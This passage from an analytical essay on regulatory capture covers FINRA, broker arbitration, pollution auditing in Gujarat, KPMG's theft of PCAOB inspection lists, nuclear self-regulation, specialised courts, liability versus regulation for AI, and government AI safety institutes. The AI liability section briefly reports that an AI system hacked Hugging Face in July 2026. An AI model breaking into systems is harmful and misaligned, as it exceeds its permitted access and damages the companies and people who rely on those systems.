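FINRA's income grows with the industry and does not depend on Congress. The SEC lost hundreds of employees in 2025, and The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports doubts that the agency could take over FINRA's thousands of examinations a year.

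The argument from speed is weaker. FINRA can settle some problems before they lead to a formal review, but contested cases can take many years. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes the case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker. FINRA took four years to investigate and penalise him, the SEC took four more to decide his appeal, and a partial rehearing and second appeal took another two. The Alliance is campaigning against FINRA's powers, but by its own account the SEC caused at least as much of the delay as FINRA.

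### Members' money, seats and exit

In 2025 FINRA collected more in fees than it had expected, and its board approved $150 million in rebates to member firms. That year its staff fell from about 4,200 to about 3,700, largely through voluntary buyouts. Pay and benefits cost roughly $261,000 per employee in 2024, so the rebates would have covered a year of pay and benefits for the roughly 500 positions lost.

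FINRA's board could have used the surplus to hire investigators, but it chose to return the money to firms, including some with representatives on the board. Returning a surplus is still reasonable for a not-for-profit body, especially one with $2.3 billion in reserves. FINRA (2026) expects those reserves to grow by another $165 million this year.

A member firm with a seat on a FINRA committee may hear about a possible rule and argue against it before FINRA files it with the SEC for public comment.

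Members can also leave FINRA, but they generally have to change their business to do so. A firm that deals in securities for the public generally has to belong, but a broker can become an investment adviser and be regulated by the SEC or a state instead. Larry Shumbres, who runs a technology company that serves such firms, told The Daily Upside that brokers and advisers would all prefer to deal directly with the SEC because it has fewer rules. If he is right, FINRA risks losing members when it becomes much stricter than the alternative. His remark also counts against the simplest version of the capture charge, since an industry that controlled FINRA would presumably want to keep it.

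### The enforcement record

In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations and worked on more than 6,500 others prompted by a specific concern. It barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235. It also suspended four firms and expelled one. It imposed $77.6 million in fines, $11.6 million more than the year before, and ordered firms and brokers to repay $17.1 million to customers. FINRA keeps fines out of its operating budget so that it does not depend on them to pay its staff.

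The number of disciplinary actions FINRA brings has been falling for years. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) cites a law firm's count of 431 in 2025, down 22% from 552 in 2024. A change in political climate may explain this decline at least as well as FINRA's reliance on its members' fees, because enforcement also fell at the SEC, which does not depend on such fees. The SEC brought about 90 actions against investment advisers and their representatives in fiscal year 2025, down about 31% from 130.

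These figures don't show how much misconduct FINRA missed. The studies of medical device inspections avoided this problem by counting later recalls. A similar test for FINRA would count the customers who later won claims against firms it had recently examined and cleared, for conduct the examiners could have found.

### Private body or public power?

Most legal challenges to FINRA come from firms and brokers who consider it too powerful. The longest-running involves Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that in 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money, ordered it to repay more than $2.3 million and barred it. FINRA later decided that the firm had broken a related order more than 35,000 times and tried to expel it through a faster procedure. In November 2024 a federal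 appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision, and FINRA changed its rules.

Alpine also argues that FINRA uses government power without government accountability. Judge Beryl Howell has since dismissed its suit, holding that FINRA is a private body and subordinate to the SEC. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

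Other challengers want jury trials. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks certain penalties for fraud, and people punished by FINRA have tried to extend the ruling. In March 2026 an appeals court rejected one of these claims because Eric Smith, the owner of a financial consulting firm, had not raised it with the SEC first. But Troutman (2026) notes that the court thought he "may well have been entitled to a jury trial". *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that in October another broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house discipline.

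A bill in the House of Representatives would move FINRA's rulemaking, examination and enforcement powers to the SEC, though it has made little progress. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a huge record of securities trading that the exchanges and FINRA run jointly. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* says the SEC found the system difficult to administer with 29 organisations sharing ownership.

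Howell's ruling and FINRA's answer to the charge of capture both rely heavily on SEC review. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers, told Financial Planning that this review is "symbolic at best" because the SEC works from a record that FINRA has compiled. A weakness that matters more for capture is that a broker can appeal a penalty, but a customer has no similar way to appeal when FINRA decides not to bring a case. Appeals therefore protect firms from overly strict decisions much better than they protect the public from lenient ones.

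### How brokerage firms get friendlier arbitrators

Nearly all American brokerage contracts require customers to take disputes to arbitration and give up their right to sue. One or three private arbitrators hear the case, and their decision is usually final. FINRA runs the system. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) covers 4,699 disputes between customers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The median customer asked for $240,000.

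FINRA's computer draws a random list of candidates, for many years ten for each place on the panel. Under rules introduced in 2007, each side could strike up to four names from a list of ten and then ranked the others. FINRA adds the two rankings together and appoints the remaining candidate with the best combined rank. (Since 2017 one of the lists has had 15 names, and each side can strike six.)

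If each side strikes four of the ten candidates and both know the candidates, the case should go to someone in the middle. Suppose candidate 1 is the most favourable to firms and candidate 10 the most favourable to customers. The firm strikes 7 to 10, the customer strikes 1 to 4, and the case goes to 5 or 6. If the customer knows nothing about the candidates and strikes four at random, the firm still strikes 7 to 10. The case then goes to someone between 1 and 6, probably with a low number, because the firm ranks those candidates highest.

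Brokerage firms know the arbitrator candidates better than customers do because they go through arbitration repeatedly. Many reportedly keep their own lists of arbitrators to strike, while most customers have no experience to draw on. Customers can get some of this knowledge by hiring a lawyer who specialises in investor arbitration. Those who did so got arbitrators who typically awarded 8 percentage points more of the amount claimed than the arbitrators of customers without a lawyer.

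Egan and colleagues measured each arbitrator's leaning by comparing awards made in the same place and period, controlling for the allegations, the financial product and the adviser's record. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less in a case of median size.

For 536 cases they also had the complete lists of candidates. In simplified form, they estimated:

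*P* = exp(γμ) / Σ exp(γμ′)

*P* is a candidate's chance of being appointed and μ is that candidate's generosity to customers. The sum covers everyone on the list, including the candidate, and μ′ is the generosity of each. If generosity made no difference, γ would be zero and everyone would have the same chance, but the estimate of γ was clearly negative. Candidates who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be appointed than those who gave above-average awards.

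The candidates on a list were competing for the same case, so it is hard to explain the result by saying that some arbitrators look friendly to firms because they hear weaker claims. The effect of the 2007 rule change also fits the idea that firms are better at choosing arbitrators. Before the change, each side could strike as many names as it liked. After FINRA limited each side to four strikes, the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

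The selection process affects how arbitrators rule as well as who gets appointed. Arbitrators earn fees only for the cases they hear, so all of them have a reason to be slightly friendlier to firms than their rivals are. In Egan and colleagues' model of this competition, appointing arbitrators without consulting either side would raise the average award by $60,000. About $36,000 of this comes from firms being better than customers at choosing whom to strike. The other $24,000 comes from the whole pool's tilt toward firms, which even an excellent lawyer cannot help a customer avoid.

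These dollar figures are less certain than the finding about appointments, because they depend on how much fairness arbitrators would give up for a fee. The model is still useful for showing how plausible reforms could backfire. For instance, it predicts that doubling arbitrators' fees would lower the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would have more to gain by pleasing firms.

This can happen without FINRA favouring anyone. It draws the names at random, an accounting firm has verified the process, and the rules give both sides the same rights. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this is probably not capture unless the firms shaped the rules in order to exploit them, though customers lose money whether or not it is capture.

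### The experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories that could cause serious pollution must hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution control board. The board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

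Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the rest, the experiment made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
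- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

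Under the existing system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Pollution, measured in a separate survey about six months after the last audits, also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them.

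Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so a few dishonest firms do not fully explain the old system's inaccuracy. A firm that wanted plants to hire it again had a reason to be lenient. The three-year limit did not remove it, because a reputation for leniency would attract other plants.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the fixed payment from a common pool, the repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus, because the same plants got all of them. The fixed fee was also nearly twice the usual price, so higher pay may have contributed to the results. Evidence from the second year suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without repeat measurements, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor to lie. If plants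 still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checking. Their argument is persuasive, but testing it would require giving different parts of the package to different plants.

The result may also depend on what is being audited. Two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare numbers, but it is much harder to check whether an auditor was right to accept a bank's estimate of how many of its loans will go bad.

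### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

Publicly traded American companies still choose and pay their own auditors. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the audits. The board examines a sample of each large audit firm's work, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated some of the readings. The sample is useful only if the firm cannot predict which audits will be in it.

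In the 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 audits it examined at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) sets out the facts that KPMG later admitted. In 2015 the firm hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. He brought the confidential list of that year's planned inspections. He testified that a senior partner told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

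Sweet also recommended a friend at the PCAOB, Cynthia Holder, for a job at KPMG. She sent him confidential information while the firm was considering her, and joined it that August. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector angry at missing a promotion, read her the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. KPMG had already issued its opinions on their accounts, but its staff could still edit the supporting files for up to 45 days. They reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and revised some.

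The inspections that followed raised no concerns about how KPMG had checked the banks' general reserves for bad loans, which had often been a problem in earlier years. In early 2017 Wada supplied another list, but a partner became suspicious when Sweet warned her of an inspection, and KPMG reported the leak. The PCAOB then inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks to replace those on the 2016 list, and found deficiencies in the work on loan losses in six. Ten banks is a small sample, and inspectors may have looked harder after the scandal, but the contrast suggests that much of KPMG's improvement had come from knowing which audits they would inspect.

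KPMG was deceiving a regulator that had judged it harshly, so the case is not evidence that the PCAOB had become lenient. It does show a harm of the revolving door that the patent study could not. Sweet was valuable to his new employer for the secrets he took with him, and a ban on lobbying former colleagues would not have stopped him using them. Restricting access to the list, choosing the sample late and making firms lock their files early would help more. KPMG now locks its files within two business days of issuing a report.

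### Nuclear operators that pay for one another's accidents

American nuclear power companies have a stronger reason to want strict checks on one another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The companies fund it and their executives sit on its board, so it looks at least as exposed to capture as FINRA. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants and reports the grades privately to the companies' chief executives.

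If the damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, federal law requires every reactor's owner to contribute, up to a limit of a little over $150 million per reactor. If the excess were $8 billion and 95 reactors contributed, the share would be about $84 million per reactor, and a company with ten reactors would pay about $840 million for an accident at another company's plant. When INPO began, the limit was only $5 million per reactor, and the companies probably worried more that another accident would turn the public against all their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after this shared danger.

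Stockbrokers are in a different position. When one firm cheats its customers, its rivals may suffer a little from the bad publicity, but they may also win those customers.

INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company did not make the necessary changes. In March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the company's board to change its leadership, and the company's leaders left. Pressure from other companies was evidently more effective once the government had closed the plant.

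INPO's contribution to safety is hard to measure. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer after 1979, but the Commission was tightening its own oversight over the same period. INPO failed to catch the corrosion at Davis-Besse before workers found it in 2002. Its reports are confidential, which may encourage plant staff to speak openly but also stops outsiders from checking whether the grades are too generous.

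### When self-regulation works

Self-regulation has worked best when one member's failure harms all the others. This gives INPO's members a reason to object to a lenient inspection of another member's plant, a reason FINRA's members mostly lack. It also helps if members cannot easily leave. The nuclear operators' mutual insurer expects them to belong to INPO, but a broker can leave FINRA by becoming an investment adviser. Finally, a public regulator must be able to find failures itself and willing to punish them. The SEC has the legal power to do this in FINRA's case, though much of its information comes from FINRA's own files.

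When the members do not share the losses, changing who appoints and pays the checkers can replace some of the missing incentive. Egan and colleagues' model and the experiment in Gujarat both support taking the choice of checker away from the firm. This would be harder for large companies, because few accounting firms can audit a global bank and a new auditor needs time to understand it. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation of auditors when Congress was writing the 2002 law, but Congress did not adopt it.

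As a smaller first step, a regulator could leave each company's main auditor in place and use a levy on all companies to pay a second firm, chosen at random, to repeat part of the audit. Neither the company nor its auditor would learn which part until the auditor had locked its files.

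## Courts as an alternative to standing regulators

Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest once the factories could no longer choose or pay them. Courts have long followed a similar principle, since a company facing a lawsuit has little say over who judges it and does not pay the judge's salary. In 2026 some American conservatives argued that lawsuits should therefore be used to regulate AI instead of a new agency. But courts have weaknesses too. Congress created the Commerce Court to hear only cases about railway regulation, and it lacked much of the usual protection against industry influence. It opened in 1911 and closed in 1913 amid charges that it served the railways.

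### Why judges are hard to capture

Most American federal judges hear many kinds of cases, from drug trials to contract disputes, so a judge may not see a particular bank again for years, whereas a resident examiner sees its staff every day. Judges also do not choose which companies to pursue. In court, the company faces an opponent who has a strong incentive to expose weak arguments. The judge usually gives public reasons that a higher court can check, while an examiner and a bank can settle the wording of a finding in private.

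Judges also have less reason than patent examiners to please a future employer, because most federal judges hold office for life and few leave for private jobs. The temptation should be greater on a specialised court, where a judge's knowledge is worth more to the parties. But Revesz (1990), in *Specialized Courts and the Administrative Lawmaking System*, looked at the careers of judges on the Tax Court and an earlier patent court and found no sign that large numbers had left the bench.

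### What courts do badly

Courts act only when somebody sues, which is usually after the harm. If a faulty product costs a million people $200 each, the total loss is $200 million, but suing would cost each of them far more than $200. Combining the claims in a class action can solve this problem, though somebody still has to discover what caused the loss. Judges may also struggle with technical evidence. Henry Friendly, an appeals judge whom Revesz quotes, thought many patents in fields such as electronics and nuclear physics were beyond a typical judge's understanding.

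*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the legal scholar Marc Galanter, describes another weakness of courts. It contrasts repeat players, such as insurance companies, with "one-shotters", such as a person injured in a car accident. An insurer can choose which cases to settle, write its contracts with future disputes in mind, get to know the court's staff and accept occasional losses. Suppose it faces 100 claims of $50,000 each and expects to lose 40 of them. It will pay about $2 million, and one bad verdict hardly matters. A single claimant with the same odds has a 60% chance of getting nothing, and may settle for $12,000 even though the claim is worth $20,000 on average. Galanter thought that new legal rules would help one-shotters less than organising them into groups that could act as repeat players.

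Scholars have used capture theory to argue that judges should review agencies' decisions more strictly. Elhauge objects, in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?*, that the groups with an advantage in lobbying have similar advantages in litigation.

### A court for the railways

Railways could challenge the orders of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in federal courts across the country. Supporters of a single specialised court complained of delays, conflicting rulings and judges who could not follow technical evidence, according to Merrill (2011), in *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model*. President Theodore Roosevelt had opposed the idea, but his successor, William Howard Taft, supported it, and Congress created the Commerce Court in June 1910.

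The law guarded against judges becoming too close to the railways. The court's five judges also belonged to the general federal appeals courts, and their first terms would end in different years (Federal Judicial Center's *Commerce Court*). Later judges would serve for five years and then return to their ordinary work, and nobody could serve two terms in a row.

Martin Knapp, chairman of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), asked Congress to specify that the new Commerce Court would have no more authority than the courts it replaced, and Congress agreed. The Supreme Court had recently begun to leave factual questions about rates to the ICC, and Knapp's amendment should have preserved that approach. But Knapp then became the Commerce Court's chief judge, and the court weighed the ICC's evidence for itself. It overturned many ICC decisions that had favoured shippers. The Supreme Court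 heard 22 appeals from the Commerce Court. It reversed 13 of the decisions, changed the result in two and upheld seven.

In February 1912 a member of the ICC brought President Taft charges of misconduct against Robert Archbald, a Commerce Court judge. That July the House of Representatives impeached Archbald on 13 charges by 223 votes to 1 (Cannon's Precedents, *The Impeachment and Trial of Robert W. Archbald*). The main charge was that, while the Erie Railroad had cases before the court, Archbald used his office to get the Erie and one of its subsidiaries to agree to sell him and a partner the subsidiary's interest in a dump of coal waste. Witnesses said he had used his position "as a club", according to Railway Age. In January 1913 the Senate convicted him on five charges and removed him from office (Annenberg Classroom, *Commerce Court Judge Is Impeached, Convicted*).

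The scandal hastened the court's end, but Congress had already tried to close it. In 1912, Taft vetoed two bills to abolish it (Karst, 1986, *Commerce Court*). President Woodrow Wilson approved a third in October 1913, and the ordinary district courts took over its cases.

### Did the railways capture it?

Opponents of the court predicted before it opened that it would favour the railways, according to *Judicial Specialization, Litigant Influence, and Substantive Policy* (Baum, 1977). Its decisions seemed to confirm this, but the usual causes of capture don't explain them well. The court began overturning the ICC's orders soon after it opened, too early for prolonged contact with railway lawyers to have changed the judges' outlook. Its chief judge came from the ICC, so old loyalties should have made him favour the agency.

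Archbald's dealings are also weaker evidence of capture than they first appear. He seems to have put pressure on the railway rather than the reverse, which is closer to extortion. A railway that gives in to such a judge may expect something in return, but the court's other four judges would still have had to agree to it.

A disagreement about the court's proper role explains more. Knapp and his colleagues thought they should form their own view of the evidence, while the Supreme Court wanted judges to defer to the ICC. Merrill suggests that the Supreme Court also saw the new court as a rival. The legal scholars Felix Frankfurter and James Landis, whom Revesz quotes, credited the Commerce Court with "undoubted courage and disinterestedness" and faulted it for ignoring public opinion.

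The rules on who could appeal gave the railways a more lasting advantage. Shippers had asked the ICC to lower the highest freight rate between Cincinnati and Chattanooga from 76 cents to 60, and it had granted only part of the reduction. The Commerce Court was willing to hear their complaint. But in *Hooker v. Knapp* (1912) and a related case, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Commerce Court could not hear complaints about the ICC's refusal to grant relief. A railway could still challenge an order to lower its rates. If the ICC set ten rates too low and ten too high, even a neutral Commerce Court could correct only the ten that hurt the railways. FINRA's appeals favour brokers over customers in much the same way.

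### What specialisation changes

The Commerce Court recreated some of the conditions of an agency. It dealt with one industry, and the railways and the ICC appeared before it constantly. Revesz argues that the greatest danger in such a court comes from appointments. Lawyers' associations help screen candidates, and for specialised courts, the lawyers who practise in that field tend to do the screening. A trade association can place a few sympathetic members on a small committee of specialists, but it would have much more trouble influencing the choice of a generalist judge, because many other groups care about that judge's other cases.

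The resulting bias may favour the government instead of industry. When officials chose the first 12 members of the Board of Tax Appeals in 1924, five came directly from the Treasury or its lawyers' office and three more had worked there earlier. Taxpayers' accountants protested that the tax collectors were appointing their own judges.

A specialised court is also easier to punish. The Commerce Court worked in only one field, so Congress could abolish it without disrupting other litigation, and its critics had no other work of the court's to defend. A court that depends on the goodwill of one industry's friends or enemies in Congress has the same problem that, according to Huntington, the ICC had when it needed the railways' support to survive.

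### The Federal Circuit and patents

Congress tried specialisation again in 1982, when it gave nearly all patent appeals to a new Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Before then, the outcome of a patent case depended heavily on where it was heard. From 1945 to 1957, courts in the Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, were almost four times more likely to enforce a patent than courts in the Second, based in New York. Companies had a strong reason to look for a favourable court, and inventors could not tell what a patent was worth.

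Congress gave the Federal Circuit several subjects besides patents, and the Senate's report said the mixture would "prevent any special interest from dominating it". That protection has weakened because patent matters now make up the overwhelming majority of the court's work, according to *Patent Court Specialization* (Kumar, 2019).

Critics say the Federal Circuit has favoured patent owners, and two unanimous Supreme Court decisions support them. *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) rejected the Federal Circuit's rule that a patent owner who wins should almost always get an order stopping the infringement. *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) rejected a rigid test that had made it harder to challenge patents on obvious inventions. But the Supreme Court hears few cases, often ones that seem wrongly decided, and its corrections have not all gone in one direction. In 2010 it found that the Federal Circuit's strict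 2008 test for patents on business methods was too rigid to be the only test.

Defenders also point out that the patent industry has no single interest. Rochelle Dreyfuss, whom Revesz cites, credits the court with making patent law more coherent. She also notes that the most powerful litigants often both own patents and use other people's inventions, so they cannot predict which side of a legal question will suit them. This argument is good for electronics, where companies routinely infringe one another's patents, but less convincing for medicines, because the makers of new drugs consistently gain from strong patents and patients pay the higher prices. Patent lawyers, whose opinions count when presidents appoint the court's judges, can earn more from stronger patents whichever side they represent.

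The record therefore suggests a shared outlook more than favours to particular firms, and the tilt may be smaller than critics believe. This is hard to judge because only one court hears patent appeals. Revesz observes that judges can compare the effects of different rules when several courts can disagree, but not when one court hears every case. Gugliuzza (2012) proposes replacing some of the Federal Circuit's other work with ordinary commercial disputes, to give its judges a better sense of when patents help or hinder innovation. Congress could also send a random sample of patent appeals to another court and compare the decisions.

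### When the easier target is the better enforcer

Giving enforcement to whichever body is hardest to corrupt can be a mistake, as the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer showed in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003). In their model, a firm will try to subvert any enforcer if that costs less than the penalty, whether through a bribe, political pressure or a team of lawyers that exhausts the other side.

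Suppose a precaution costs a firm $10 million, and without it there is a 10% chance of a serious accident. A court can punish the firm only after an accident, so the penalty must be large to make the precaution worthwhile. A regulator can check for the precaution before any accident and will usually notice if it is missing, so a much smaller fine is enough.

| | Court | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of facing a penalty without the precaution | 10% | 80% |
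| Penalty | $120 million | $15 million |
| Cost of subverting the enforcer | $60 million | $20 million |
| Expected cost of skipping the precaution | $6 million | $12 million |

After an accident, the firm would rather spend $60 million subverting the court than pay $120 million. It therefore expects skipping the precaution to cost 10% of $60 million, which is less than the $10 million the precaution costs. Subverting the regulator is three times cheaper but still costs more than the fine, so the firm would pay the fine, and it does better to take the precaution. In general, the firm takes the precaution when:

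*q* × min(*F*, *X*) ≥ *c*

Here *q* is the chance of facing a penalty, *F* is the penalty, *X* is the cost of subverting the enforcer and *c* is the cost of the precaution. The smaller of *F* and *X* matters because the firm will pay whichever is less. If subverting the regulator cost $5 million and subverting the court cost $150 million, the expected cost to the firm would be $4 million under the regulator and $12 million under the court, so the court would be the better choice. Neither would work if both were cheap to subvert.

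Glaeser and Shleifer use this reasoning to explain why Americans turned from lawsuits to agencies between 1887 and 1917. Railways and other large companies had become rich enough to overwhelm local courts, and the damages they faced gave them a reason to do so. The explanation fits Novak's point that reformers created commissions partly because business already had too much power over judges. However, the model assumes that the regulator knows which precaution to require, and a regulator may require the wrong one for a new technology.

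### Polish regulators and Czech judges

An enforcer also needs a reason to make an effort. *Coase versus the Coasians* (2001), by Glaeser, Simon Johnson and Shleifer, compares the incentives of judges and regulators. The title refers to economists who followed Ronald Coase and preferred courts to regulators. A judge gains little from spending weeks untangling a company's accounts, and may dismiss a complicated complaint. A government can reward regulators for uncovering violations, though this may also encourage them to report violations that never happened.

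The study compares the stock markets that Poland and the Czech Republic created after communism. Poland had strict disclosure rules and an independent commission that was keen to enforce them. It also licensed brokers, who risked losing their business if they didn't help keep the market honest. The Czech government regulated lightly and left investors to rely more on the courts, which had little experience with such cases. Insiders stripped so many Czech companies of their assets that the practice became known as "tunnelling". Hundreds of companies left the Prague exchange, while the Polish market grew and attracted new ones.

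A comparison of two countries cannot rule out other causes. The Czech government had put more than a thousand companies on the exchange at once by giving citizens vouchers for shares, and many of those companies were never suited to being listed. The study also covers the Polish commission's first decade, when Bernstein's life cycle predicts that a regulator will be zealous. It is good evidence that a motivated regulator can outperform passive judges, but it cannot show how long the motivation lasts.

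### Liability in place of an AI regulator

In September 2026 Judge Glock (Judge is his first name), director of research at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that AI may need no regulator of its own. Townhall's *Here’s What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (2026) reports his proposal to rely on tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them. Under his proposal, if an AI company's system knocked out a power plant, the company would pay for the damage. The company would then try to prevent real harm rather than satisfy official experts whom it might win over.

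Another column in Townhall, by Erick Erickson, argues that liability is less likely than compulsory audits to protect big companies from small rivals. Audits have a fixed cost that large companies can easily absorb but a start-up may not be able to, while liability grows with the harm a product does. Erickson says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote nearly all of the column, which accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

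Courts can also force a company to hand over documents, which reduces the dependence on companies for information that weakened the FAA. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, notes that jury trials revealed evidence Meta had concealed about the harm its products did to children (Khan, in *Slippery slop*). But that evidence came out almost a decade after Meta began promising to govern itself. Khan wants prosecutors and regulators to use existing law against AI companies immediately, and Congress to consider compulsory testing and independent supervision. She also complains that American judges now go easy on corporate lawbreaking, which would make lawsuits a weaker substitute for regulation.

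The economist Steven Shavell compared legal liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when firms understand the risks better than officials do, as AI developers usually do. It works badly when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or would probably not be sued for it. Both problems could be severe with AI.

Suppose a developer worth $300 billion could spend $5 billion to remove a 1% chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion. The precaution would save society $20 billion on average. But the developer can lose no more than $300 billion, so the precaution would save it only $3 billion on average, and it has no financial reason to pay for it. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but insurers can go bankrupt too. Liability would also fail, however much money the developer and its insurer had, if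 a disaster killed most of the people who might sue or destroyed the courts.

Proving that an AI caused harm may be difficult even in ordinary cases. A woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that the suspect planned the attack with ChatGPT's help (DT Next's *Product liability*). A court may have to decide what would have happened without the chatbot. The editorial suggests that legislatures consider strict liability, the rule that makes a tiger's owner pay for a bite no matter how carefully the owner guarded the animal. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the AI caused the harm, and they could collect only if the company was able to pay.

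Glock concedes that when an AI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, he saw no tort case unless somebody had suffered actual damage. This limitation matters even more for safety, because such near misses are often the best warning before a disaster, and a regulator can act on them. Criminal law might apply, but a prosecutor would normally have to show more than that a company's system was dangerous.

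Some supporters of regulation oppose creating a new agency. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout objects that AI companies themselves want an AI-only regulator and a federal law overriding the states. Ramzanali and Lenhart, by contrast, argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that relying on laws written for other industries has left gaps that only a new expert agency can fill. The agency would also cover competition and data protection, which might make it harder for a few AI developers to dominate the agency, much as a varied docket was supposed to protect the Federal Circuit.

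Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable but rejects the idea that this makes regulation unnecessary. He is right that Congress can provide for both. A regulator could require tests and respond to near misses, while people who suffered harm could sue without the regulator's permission. A developer trying to escape scrutiny would then have to win over the agency and defeat its victims in court. But victims would lose that recourse if agency approval made a developer immune from lawsuits. The late-fee dispute shows the danger, because the OCC's interpretation of the law was enough to defeat Barbara Smiley's claim against Citibank.

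## Government AI safety institutes

Because lawsuits usually begin after harm has occurred, several governments have created bodies to examine advanced AI models earlier, often before release. The British and American bodies depend on agreements that AI companies can refuse, while the European Union can fine a company for refusing. All three deal with the same few companies year after year, which exposes them to many of the pressures that bank examiners and the FAA faced.

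### Three bodies with different powers

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It belongs to the science ministry and has no regulatory powers. It tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, publishes research, and gives away its testing software. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff. The documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities the British institute found and none from the American one.

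The American body also dates from 2023 and is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A government loan brings this year's total to about $15 million. Congress has never formally authorised the centre, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes.

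CAISI has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model itself can do.

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission and had more than 125 staff in 2025. It oversees the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

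These powers are only four months old, so there is little record to judge them by. The AI Office also has the job of promoting AI in Europe, and Japan's nuclear regulator suffered from a similar combination of oversight and promotion.

### Access that a company can withdraw

An institute without legal powers may publish a damaging finding about a company and need the same company's next model three months later. Suppose that publishing a finding, rather than only telling the company, would prevent an extra $10 million of harm. If a year's access to the company's models prevents $200 million of harm, the institute does better to stay quiet whenever publishing would raise the chance of losing access by more than 5 percentage points. In general, publishing is worthwhile when:

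*g* > *p* × *A*

Here *g* is the extra benefit of publishing, *p* is how much publishing raises the chance of losing access, and *A* is what the access is worth to the public. The figures are invented, but they show how an institute that wants only to protect the public could still shield a company. Compulsory access brings *p* close to zero, which is the main advantage of the European law. Officials would still depend on companies for information, because they have to know what to ask for, as the FAA did with MCAS.

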